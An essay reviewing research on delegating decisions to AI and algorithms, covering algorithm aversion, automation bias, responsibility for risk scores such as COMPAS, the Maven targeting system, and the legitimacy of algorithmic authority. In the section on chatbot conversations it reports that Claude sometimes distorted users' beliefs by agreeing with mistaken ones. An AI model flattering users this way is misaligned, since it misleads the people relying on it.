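Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting, with money at stake. They measured how willing the same participants were to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they delegated more readily to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that 292 participants in a prediction task chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time.

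Most of these experiments asked people to hand over a decision completely, which is a larger step than consulting a decision aid. Some of Sele and Chugunova's participants could adjust the recommendation, which made them more willing to take it but made their decisions less accurate. A high control premium is therefore weaker evidence against aids than it looks, because users of an aid still make the final decision.

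People care more about having the final say in some decisions than in others. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked people to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each either made a recommendation that the participant could reject or made the decision automatically, and each offered either good or modest results. The abstract gives 841 participants, although the three samples described add up to 631. The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each feature explained. Ranges cover the separate figures for the algorithm and the human.

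| Decision | Results on offer | Explained by results | Explained by final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 3% or 21% return | 20–26% | 1–2% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 3% or 21% return | 21–25% | under 1% |
| Imagined choice of a date | 75% or 95% accurate match | 8–10% | 13–15% |

People cared little about control over money but a good deal about control over whom they would meet, which is roughly what Raz's independence condition would suggest. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because a 21% return is seven times as good as a 3% return, while a 95% match is only somewhat better than a 75% match. With a larger gap in accuracy, people might have cared more about accuracy than control in dating too. The dating result is also limited because no participant went on a date.

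People had no general preference for humans over algorithms in the investment studies, but slightly preferred humans in dating. When they had the final say with the algorithm but not with the human matchmaker, they clearly favored the algorithm.

### Handing over a moral decision

Sometimes people would rather not decide. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people in two studies a choice between two charitable donations, either $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. In most versions the experimenters paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant.

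In the first study, with 800 people, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was a person. In the second, which used broader German and American samples, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most people still decided for themselves, but participants were much more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than earlier research on attitudes to AI would suggest.

Their reasons for delegating were not especially good. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, although they knew nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate other participants. In the second study, people who could delegate to the AI rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5). People who could delegate only to a human showed no such difference. Hüholt and Szech conclude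 that some people convinced themselves to trust the AI because they wanted to avoid the responsibility. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to treat a wish to delegate as evidence that the delegate decides well.

People's preference for machines may also reverse when the decision is about them. In Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler's (2022) *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, workers competing for a job chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them. In the basic version, they chose the manager more often.

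### What people hand over to chatbots

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments since 2020 and finds that people both underuse good AI and rely too much on bad AI. Experiments with shapes and lotteries can't show whether underuse or overreliance is more common when someone asks a chatbot about a marriage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

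A small language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

- **Value judgements.** The user leaves moral questions to the AI, for instance by asking it whether they are a good person.
- **Actions.** The user leaves decisions that depend on their values to the AI, by repeatedly asking what to do or say.
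- **Beliefs.** The AI may distort the user's view of reality, usually by agreeing with a mistaken belief.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases of people handing over value judgements or actions were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

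The 8% includes the risk of distorted beliefs, so it does not measure how many people let Claude make decisions about their romantic relationships. It also depends on where the model drew the line between mild and moderate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale the two ratings could still often fall on opposite sides of that line.

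Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for harm more than harm itself, since a conversation seldom reveals what someone values. They found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. They detected no clear cases of a user adopting a value judgement that was not their own.

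In some of the more worrying conversations, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. They seem to have sent the messages mostly unchanged. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

So people hand over a good deal to chatbots in the area where Schaap and colleagues' participants most wanted control. The two findings are compatible, because people who ask a chatbot about their relationship have already chosen to seek help, and the data leave out everyone who preferred not to. Chatbot users also keep the final say. A man who copies out a message the chatbot drafted for his girlfriend can still decide not to send it, so he may feel in control even though he contributed almost nothing to what she reads.

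Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe risks than to conversations in general. They may have had good reason, since Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. But a user's approval at the time is weak evidence that they will still be glad of the advice a month later.

### What a preference for control proves

Refusing an aid need not be a mistake if the person knows what they would gain from it. Suppose an app would raise the expected return on a man's savings by £40 a year, but he would give up to £50 a year to choose his own investments. By his own standards, he is better off refusing the app. If it would raise his expected return by £400 a year, he would be better off using it.

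He has to work out what choosing is worth to him, because he can't take the £50 figure from the experiments. Most of them involved a few pounds and decisions with no lasting importance, and more than a quarter of Freundt and colleagues' participants would have paid to avoid choosing.

He should also ask why he wants control. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may value choice because the things they choose for themselves usually suit them better, and because choosing teaches them what works. Participants had no taste to satisfy and nothing to learn when choosing between the shapes, but they still paid to keep control. If the man keeps control out of the same habit, he may want to drop it once he sees how much it costs him. If he enjoys following companies and learns from his mistakes, he has a reason to keep choosing even after he finds out that the app is better.

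His preference doesn't entitle him to impose the cost on anyone else, any more than the tax adviser's enjoyment of working unaided did. Suppose he also manages the savings of his sister, who has dementia, and the app would earn her an extra £40 a year. If he would give up £50 a year of his own money to go on choosing her investments, he could pay her the £40 and still be content, but he has no right to leave her £40 a year poorer.

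## Professionals and officials who must answer for their decisions

A doctor, judge or social worker may have a reason to turn down a better aid because other people will hold them to account for the result. If a social worker removes a child from home because of a computer's score, the mother will ask why, and the social worker may have no honest answer. Professionals can't justify turning down the aid by saying that they enjoy deciding, because they are deciding for other people.

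### What answering for a decision requires

*The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship to explain what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome. The captain is in charge of the ship's safety, helps cause the wreck by drinking, and has the mental capacity and information to know better. A captain who hit an uncharted rock would have helped cause the wreck but would not be to blame for it. Rubel and colleagues add that a responsible person owes others an account of what they intended and why, in terms those others can understand.

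A person who uses a decision aid needs control over the decision, enough knowledge to judge it, and reasons they can state and defend. An aid can weaken all three without changing the person's job description.

Suppose a social worker decides which reports of child neglect to investigate, and her agency introduces a risk score from 1 to 20. She used to read 12 reports in an eight-hour day. The agency expects the score to save time, so it now wants her to read 40 and to get a supervisor's signature whenever she departs from the score. She may still overrule it, but she has 12 minutes for each report instead of 40, and agreeing with it is much easier.

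She also knows less about what she is deciding. The score draws on old benefit and police records, and nobody has told her that it doesn't account for who lives in the house now. So she can't tell that it leaves out, for example, a grandmother who has moved in to look after the children.

Then a father asks why she sent an investigator to his home. She signed the form, but she can tell him only that he scored 17, not what he did to get that score, so he can't dispute it or correct what led to it.

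Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, observe that staff usually keep the final responsibility when their organisation introduces an AI decision aid, but rarely have a say in whether to adopt it. They argue that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for a system's output unless that person has the skill and knowledge to question it.

Social workers were short of time long before risk scores, and "I had a bad feeling about the family" is also a weak reason for a decision. The aid may still improve a social worker's decisions. The problem is that the agency has changed how she makes them but still expects her to answer for them as if it hadn't.

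### Whether people can catch an aid's mistakes

Agencies often reply that a person checks every output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on such checks and compared them with earlier research on how people work with automated systems. Most of that research suggests that people can't do what the policies require.

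One problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system and look less carefully. It leads people to miss a danger because no alert appeared, and to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants had to spot faulty advice from a system that had worked well until then. All of them checked the advice too little, at least to some extent.

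Better aids can make this worse, because people watch a system less closely once it has proved reliable. Suppose the social worker's score is badly wrong once in 200 reports. At 40 reports a day, she sees about one such error a week. To catch it she has to check all 200 scores carefully, and hardly anyone keeps that up. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, described the monitor's job as "an impossible task". Staff are also expected to judge when the system has gone wrong, even though their employer brought it in because it outperforms them.

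When people overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

There is some evidence on the other side. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen calls about child neglect with the help of an algorithm, overrode many of its errors and narrowed the gap it would have produced between black and white children. They may have managed this because they could weigh facts about the family that the algorithm left out.

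Much of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and laboratory tasks, but the problem persists with language models. In Chanda and colleagues' study, some doctors abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

People generally decide better with AI than alone, and nothing here shows that professionals are an exception. But a professional who uses an aid will let some of its errors through and then have to answer for them. Whether that is fair depends largely on who chose the aid. A surgeon who buys a model for her own practice, knowing its error rate, has accepted the risk. The social worker did not accept that risk, so her agency should answer for errors that nobody in her position could have caught.

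### Responsibility gaps and shifted blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A learning system changes its own rules as it runs, so its maker and its user may both have too little control over it to deserve the blame. One of his examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child.

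Rubel and colleagues answer that Matthias looks only at the moment of the injury. Suppose the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. The manufacturer may not have been able to predict this accident, but it chose to sell a heavy, unpredictable machine for use around small children, and it can be asked to explain that choice. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but they warn that claiming one can be a way to escape blame.

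That would be a case of agency laundering, though their main example of it involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but wants to avoid a fight. So the head appoints a committee of people who are certain to vote for abolition, and when colleagues complain, says that the committee decided. People launder their agency when they are responsible for a matter, give another person or system a role in it, and present that person or system as neutral or reliable. This hides how far the outcome was their own doing, so they fail to account for it properly.

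That failure to account separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Another head might appoint a committee because they believe in democratic government, while foreseeing how it would vote. This head owes colleagues an explanation only for appointing the committee, and can give one. A hospital is in the same position if it adopts a diagnostic model because it has tested the model, and says so.

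By contrast, Rubel and colleagues think Houston's schools laundered their agency when they fired teachers over scores from a system called EVAAS. The schools defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress but told the teachers they were ineffective, a different claim that the scores did not support.

Blame can also shift down to the person using the system. Police in Detroit arrested a black man because of a false facial recognition match. Green recounts that the technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green argues that those who chose to adopt it bore more of the responsibility. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone", after the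 part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A professional has good reason to refuse that role. But an officer who used a system with that error rate without checking anything was also careless, so the officer and the chief share the blame.

Green disagrees with Rubel and colleagues about Eric Loomis's case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required independent factors to support the sentence. Rubel and colleagues think this prevents laundering, because judges must still give their own reasons. Green considers the ruling circular, because consulting a score is pointless if it may never change a sentence, and a judge who lets it change one breaks the court's condition.

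Green has the better argument. In experiments, risk scores led judges and law students to give more weight to risk, apparently without realising it. A judge could therefore sincerely write down independent reasons for a sentence that the score had increased. The ruling establishes who must answer for the sentence but does little to ensure that the stated reasons are the real ones. A judge who declined to look at the score could at least be sure that it had not shaped the reasons given in court.

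### Judges who ignored a risk tool

In July 2020, criminal courts across Pennsylvania began receiving the output of a new risk tool at sentencing. The tool gives each defendant a score from 0 to 18, based on age, sex, previous convictions and a few other facts. Judges don't see the score. A box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk of reconviction, and "NA" for everyone else. The box is meant to prompt the judge to order a report on the defendant's background, which might point to an alternative sentence.

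To learn how judges used the tool, Pruss approached 86 of them and interviewed the 15 who agreed, from five counties, for half an hour to two hours each. She also interviewed probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, which built the tool. Only two of the 15 judges consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report.

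The judges' most common reason for not using the tool was that it did not help them. Some ordered a report in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never, and none wanted to change their practice. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. Many also knew little about the tool. One did not believe the county used it and phoned a supervising judge during the interview with Pruss.

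Doubts about risk scores in general usually came second. About half of the judges said the tool ignored the defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias, though others thought its biases were smaller than people's. Experienced judges often said the tool might help newer colleagues. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'.

Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms can't explain the result, because a small majority of the judges supported using risk assessment at some stage and many wanted more data. She attributes it to how the tool was developed and introduced. After years of public protest, the commission had removed the tool's most controversial parts, including the scores, which left judges with very little to look at. The commission also meant the tool to change a habit that judges wanted to keep, and its training campaign collapsed when the pandemic began.

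The finding that judges ignored the risk tool is fairly secure, although Pruss interviewed only fifteen volunteers and had campaigned locally against technology of this kind. Judges who agree to discuss the tool are probably more interested in it than most, and the commission's own figures show no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss's explanation is plausible, but interviews can't show how judges would have treated a more informative tool.

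Few of the judges' reasons concerned answerability, but one that did was very good. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant may spend that time in jail. One judge would not keep someone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". The judge could name a definite harm to the defendant, and the words "Additional Information" included no reason to accept that harm. Another judge's remark, "elected to be a judge, not a robot", is a weaker reason. Voters presumably elect judges to sentence well, and it is disputed whether a risk score would help them do that.

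Professionals and officials must also answer for declining an aid. A judge who had never noticed the box could not explain ignoring it, and the state had not asked for an explanation.

### The Maven targeting system

The American military's use of the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran had far higher stakes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to do it. Palantir makes Maven, which has used Anthropic's model Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says Claude helps identify points of interest but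 does not directly create targets.

On that first day, 28 February, an American strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 100 children.

Whoever approved the strike may have had formal authority but little of the control or knowledge needed to answer for it. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir's platform can automate parts of the process so that a person only approves the target, though this doesn't establish how officers used it that day. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The military had classified the building as a naval facility, but it had since become a school. The analyst's note went unseen, partly because the relevant computer systems were not connected. An officer could have explained the strike by saying the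 building was a naval facility, but that would have been false.

Palantir answered that its military customers set the policy on who makes which decision, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, which draws on BBC reporting. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) adds that Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

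The Pentagon was no more forthcoming. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted a complaint that after 80 days, "we have not taken responsibility for that attack". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings.

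The military decides whom to attack, as Palantir says. But a company that designs the screen on which officers approve targets has some influence over how well they can check those targets, and it can be asked to account for that design. Amodei's reply points to a different problem, that a supplier can't answer for its model's part in a strike if it can't find out what that part was.

It is much less clear that refusing Maven would have saved the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed, so the headline overstates AI's role. An official quoted by Egypt Independent likewise said that the failures went back years and involved many layers. Officers working from the same records without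 Maven might have picked the same building, although analysts who spent hours on each target would have had more chance of noticing that the site had changed.

There were also doubts about how well Maven worked. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Later versions may do better, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

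If a person needs ten minutes to check each target against recent images, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can find seven more people, so the software's speed is a poor excuse for approving a strike that nobody could defend. A commander who can't get those people, or can't get them the images, should slow down.

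### Refusals that protect the professional

Answerability can also give professionals a selfish reason to refuse an aid. Suppose a doctor working alone misses 20 cancers among 1,000 patients. An aid would help her catch 12 of those 20 but lead her to miss 4 others that she would have caught alone, so she would miss 12 in total, 8 fewer than before. Her patients would be better off overall, but she may feel worse off, because those 4 patients could say that she would have found their cancer if she hadn't listened to a machine. If she declines the aid, the 12 patients it would have helped will probably never know, so they won't complain.

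A doctor may prefer not to consult an AI aid because, if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong, she leaves a record that a lawyer can use against her. Avoiding the aid protects her from that but does not help the patient.

A professional can't excuse herself by saying she doesn't understand how the aid works. Doctors answer every day for relying on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain. But they should know whether someone has tested the instrument on patients like theirs, how often it errs and in which direction, and when not to use it. A doctor who can say "this test misses one case in 50, so I repeated it because your symptoms fitted" has given a good account of her decision. Ferreira defends this kind of division of labour.

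Validating an AI decision aid addresses only part of an official's decision. Researchers can test how often a risk score correctly predicts reconviction, but a judge must also explain why that risk justifies two years in prison rather than one, and no test of the score can supply that reason.

Failing to use a better aid may eventually become negligent. The law generally judges doctors against reasonably competent colleagues, and English courts usually accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors would support, provided it is logically defensible. Declining an aid therefore carries fairly little legal risk as long as few doctors use it. NICE has given AI tools for prostate scans only temporary backing, so it is hard to argue that a British radiologist who works without one is already negligent.

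Following common practice doesn't always protect a profession from liability. In 1932 an American appeal court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug companies didn't supply radios. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Most American courts still give more weight to medical custom than the Washington court did.

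The radio and the eye test were cheap and harmless, and nobody doubted that they worked. A diagnostic system that has succeeded only in simulations has not yet been shown to be safe or effective for real patients. If trials show that it saves patients in ordinary hospitals, a doctor who still declines it will need a better reason than habit or fear of being blamed for its mistakes.

### Fixing the arrangement or declining the aid

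Better records can solve part of the problem. If the social worker writes down her own view and her reasons before she sees the score, a later reader can tell what the score changed. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can also improve how they use an algorithm. Some agencies require a written reason for overruling a score. They should sometimes require one for following it too, because otherwise agreeing with the score will remain easier than overruling it.

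The agency should also test its claims about human checks. It could give its social workers old reports whose outcomes it knows, including 20 with wrong scores. If they catch only three of the errors, it should stop telling families that a person checks every score. Green would go further. Before using a system, public agencies would have to publish their evidence for it, including evidence that staff can oversee it, and win public approval. That would expose many weak systems, but it would also delay some useful ones.

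When an aid is good but makes some errors that staff cannot catch, the remedy is to share the liability. A hospital that orders its doctors to use a model should pay for harm from mistakes that a careful doctor would have missed, and a supplier should pay if it hid a known defect. Adensamer and colleagues offer guidelines and a digital tool for mapping who is responsible for what before an organisation introduces such a system. Without an agreement on liability, whoever signed off on the decision is likely to be blamed.

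A professional who must answer for a decision has a stronger case for declining an aid when she would have to give reasons that she doesn't have and can't get. A judge, for example, can fairly disregard a risk score if the state won't say how often it is wrong for defendants like the one in court. The case is weaker when declining would lead to deaths, as it might with a well-tested aid for detecting sepsis. A doctor should then use the aid, record what she doesn't know about it, and press the hospital for that information.

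Employees often can't refuse an aid, because their employer has made it part of the job. A social worker, for example, may have to read an aid's scores, and they may well help her. But she can still refuse to sign a statement that she has properly reviewed 40 reports in a day.

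## Who has the right to decide by algorithm

A judge needs the right to impose a sentence as well as good reasons for it. An accountant who can assess his neighbours' taxes accurately still has no right to tax them, and being good at deciding doesn't seem to make anyone's power over others legitimate, or morally permissible. A court or agency that adopts a decision aid can hand part of its decision to people who never had the right to make it.

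COMPAS, the risk score in Eric Loomis's case, is the standard example. Its developer, Northpointe, had to make choices that only look technical. In a hypothetical case, a company scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. Half of group A and 30% of group B would reoffend if released.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Share of these who would reoffend | 70% | 70% |
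| Labelled low risk | 400 | 800 |
| Share of these who would reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| Harmless people labelled high risk | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (9%) |

Each label means the same thing in both groups, which seems fair, but it seems unfair that a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the high-risk label. If the groups reoffend at different rates, and some people with the high-risk label turn out to be harmless, no score can be fair in both ways. Northpointe and the news organisation ProPublica had roughly this argument about COMPAS in 2016. ProPublica objected that black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have had high scores. Northpointe answered that a given score meant about the same for both groups.

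When Northpointe chose a definition of fairness for its risk score, it in effect chose for the courts that used the score. Lazar (2024) points out in *Automatic Authorities* that an individual could once influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. The head of Northpointe could do it by preferring one definition of fairness to another.

### Who, how and what for

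*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt 2024) builds on three questions that Lazar asks about power. The first is what the power is for. Courts that use COMPAS want to protect the public without locking people up needlessly, and hardly anyone objects to that. The second is how someone uses the power, for instance whether they treat like cases alike, give reasons and allow appeals. Loomis's complaint that he could not understand or dispute his score falls under this question. The third is who holds the power, and by what right. A Wisconsin judge holds office under the state's constitution, while Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, had a contract.

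Stone and Mittelstadt argue that good answers about ends and methods do not settle who should decide. An investor with an excellent record may have a friend who recklessly buys risky shares. She would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but this gives her no right to manage it.

Lazar gives the example of phone apps that health authorities wanted during the COVID-19 pandemic to trace infected people's contacts. The apps worked well only with a Bluetooth system that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies designed it to protect privacy, so it did not create the central record of contacts that would have helped human tracers. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision.

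Lazar argues that who decides matters even if the decision is good, because one person's power over another counts against freedom, social equality and collective self-government, however kind the powerful person is. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he says that people have good reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator just because he is a dictator. He adds that, in practice, people who hold power illegitimately are unlikely to keep using it wisely.

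These reasons count against using a decision aid, but they can be outweighed. The apartheid government had no right to rule South Africa, but Stone and Mittelstadt accept that it could permissibly enforce the law against murder. An unauthorised decision aid might likewise be worth using if enough were at stake, although someone would still have a fair complaint about who was in charge.

### Public acceptance

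Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. This usage goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Abiri (2026) adopts it in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* and points out that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis if people didn't recognise its authority. Social media companies gave more people a way to be heard, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

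Acceptance matters in practice because people are more likely to cooperate with an authority they consider legitimate. But Stone and Mittelstadt object to treating acceptance as proof of a right to rule. Someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate means that the police have no right to use it, whatever the public thinks. The public can also be mistaken, as it was about Enron and Volkswagen before their frauds were exposed. Mistakes are especially likely with algorithms because people stop questioning systems they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies keep the details secret.

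Experiments suggest that people's reasons for acceptance are mixed. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a study in which participants earned money and owed a 30% tax that went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a vote. The more influence they got, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. However, most expected other people's votes to go to causes they liked themselves. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly so that the money would go where they preferred.

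*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among participants. Participants did not think the division was fairer after learning how the algorithm made it. They did think it was fairer when they could discuss and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. They may have valued being heard, or they may just have discovered that they couldn't improve on the result.

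A court that found that a discussion session made defendants happier with COMPAS would have learned how to keep using it, but not whether Northpointe should be choosing between kinds of fairness. Abiri similarly argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, can make those decisions more orderly but can't justify Meta having so much power over public debate.

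### Consent

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three things that might give someone the right to decide by algorithm, and expect that different systems will need different ones. Consent is the most familiar. If people freely agree to let someone decide for them, that person's power is an extension of their own freedom. Their agreement must be informed and voluntary, meaning they know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative.

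COMPAS fails badly on the second count, because a defendant can't take his case to a court that doesn't use the score. Stone and Mittelstadt note that the same problem arises when every provider of a service uses algorithms, or when the only one that doesn't is too far away. A loan applicant faces this problem if all the local lenders use the same model. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so they are more likely to be subject to a system they never really accepted.

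Stone and Mittelstadt also doubt that consent can be informed, because many people will never understand how a complex model works. This objection is less convincing, because people mainly need to know how often a risk score is wrong, and a company could tell them that. Doctors similarly rely on blood tests without knowing the chemistry. But even a defendant who understood COMPAS perfectly could not take the case elsewhere.

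Consent therefore works mostly where little is at stake. Someone who dislikes how a shop's loyalty scheme picks its discounts can pay full price.

### Public reason

The philosopher John Rawls had an answer for cases where people can't opt out. Reasonable citizens disagree about religion and morality, so he held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Officials should be able to defend those essentials with reasons that all citizens can share, such as equal basic rights and uncontroversial science. Binns, whose work Stone and Mittelstadt discuss, suggests holding algorithmic decisions to a similar standard. (A related test asks whether the people whom a system judges could reasonably endorse it.)

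For COMPAS, this would rule out a score that counted Catholics as riskier because the designer thought their religion false. But shared reasons don't settle much else. A high-risk threshold that catches more future offenders also flags more harmless people, and somebody has to decide how many harmless people the state may detain to prevent one robbery. Reasonable citizens disagree about that number. They also disagree about the two kinds of fairness in the table, and each side can cite equality.

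Rawls applied public reason to a society's basic institutions and rights, and never expected it to settle such details. Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. Some systems may have become so important that they are part of those basic institutions, as Iason Gabriel has argued. Some small groups, such as a profession, may also share enough beliefs to agree on details, but defendants in criminal courts aren't such a group.

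### Democratic authorisation

People who can't agree on what a score should do can still have equal influence over who decides. Stone and Mittelstadt consider this the most promising basis for a right to decide by algorithm. It doesn't require citizens to vote on every threshold or understand the software. In insurance, for example, a parliament decides who may sell policies, how much capital they must hold and which kinds of discrimination are unlawful, and insurers set premiums within those limits.

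A legislature could treat risk scores the same way. It could decide what the score is for, which facts about a defendant may go into it, which kind of fairness comes first and how many false alarms are tolerable. The company's statisticians would then work out how to meet those requirements.

German constitutional law already requires something like this of the state. Engel explains that any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit basis in a statute, and that the officials who carry it out must be appointed through a chain that leads back to parliament. Private bodies may exercise delegated powers, but the state has to justify the exception, for instance by pointing to their superior expertise.

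Loomis got much less than that. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges could use COMPAS scores and required a written warning with each one that Northpointe, the developer, kept its method secret and that nobody had completed a study checking the score on Wisconsin's population. These requirements mostly addressed how judges should use a score. The court had the authority to let judges consult COMPAS, and did so, but it left the choice between kinds of fairness with the company.

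Pennsylvania's tool came closer to democratic control, since a public commission built it and then cut it back after protests, but most of the judges Pruss interviewed ignored it. Authorisation settles who may decide, but it doesn't guarantee that the aid will be useful.

Democratic authorisation also has a weakness, because citizens never have equal influence. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a flawed democratic process can still give a system some legitimacy. That seems right for a tax or planning system, because the people it affects can vote. It is harder to accept for risk scores, since Wisconsin, like many American states, bars people from voting while they serve a sentence for a serious crime. A legislature that approves a sentencing tool should at least hear from people who have been through the courts.

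### The threat of algocracy

Even an authorised system may be one that nobody can follow. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
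2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can take part in its decisions and understand them.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gets the first premise from theories that require power to be justifiable to people in terms they can follow. This is close to the publicity requirement, under which citizens must be able to tell whether power over them is used legitimately and with proper authority. He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is room, so books might sit next to kettles. Workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public administration could become similarly hard for people to follow as agencies add one system on top of another. He thinks citizens should be able to examine the factors a tax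 algorithm uses to pick out likely evaders, not just know that it does so.

Human review would help less than it seems to. If only specialists can check the algorithm, the public has to rely on them, and experts end up governing in place of the algorithm.

In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) softens the first premise so that a lack of understanding is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but one that other things can outweigh. To consider the alternative, he imagines Queen Oona, who tries her subjects for crimes and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. She begins to consult a sage who never explains herself, and independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts become more accurate. Most people would rather be tried by the queen with the sage's advice than without it.

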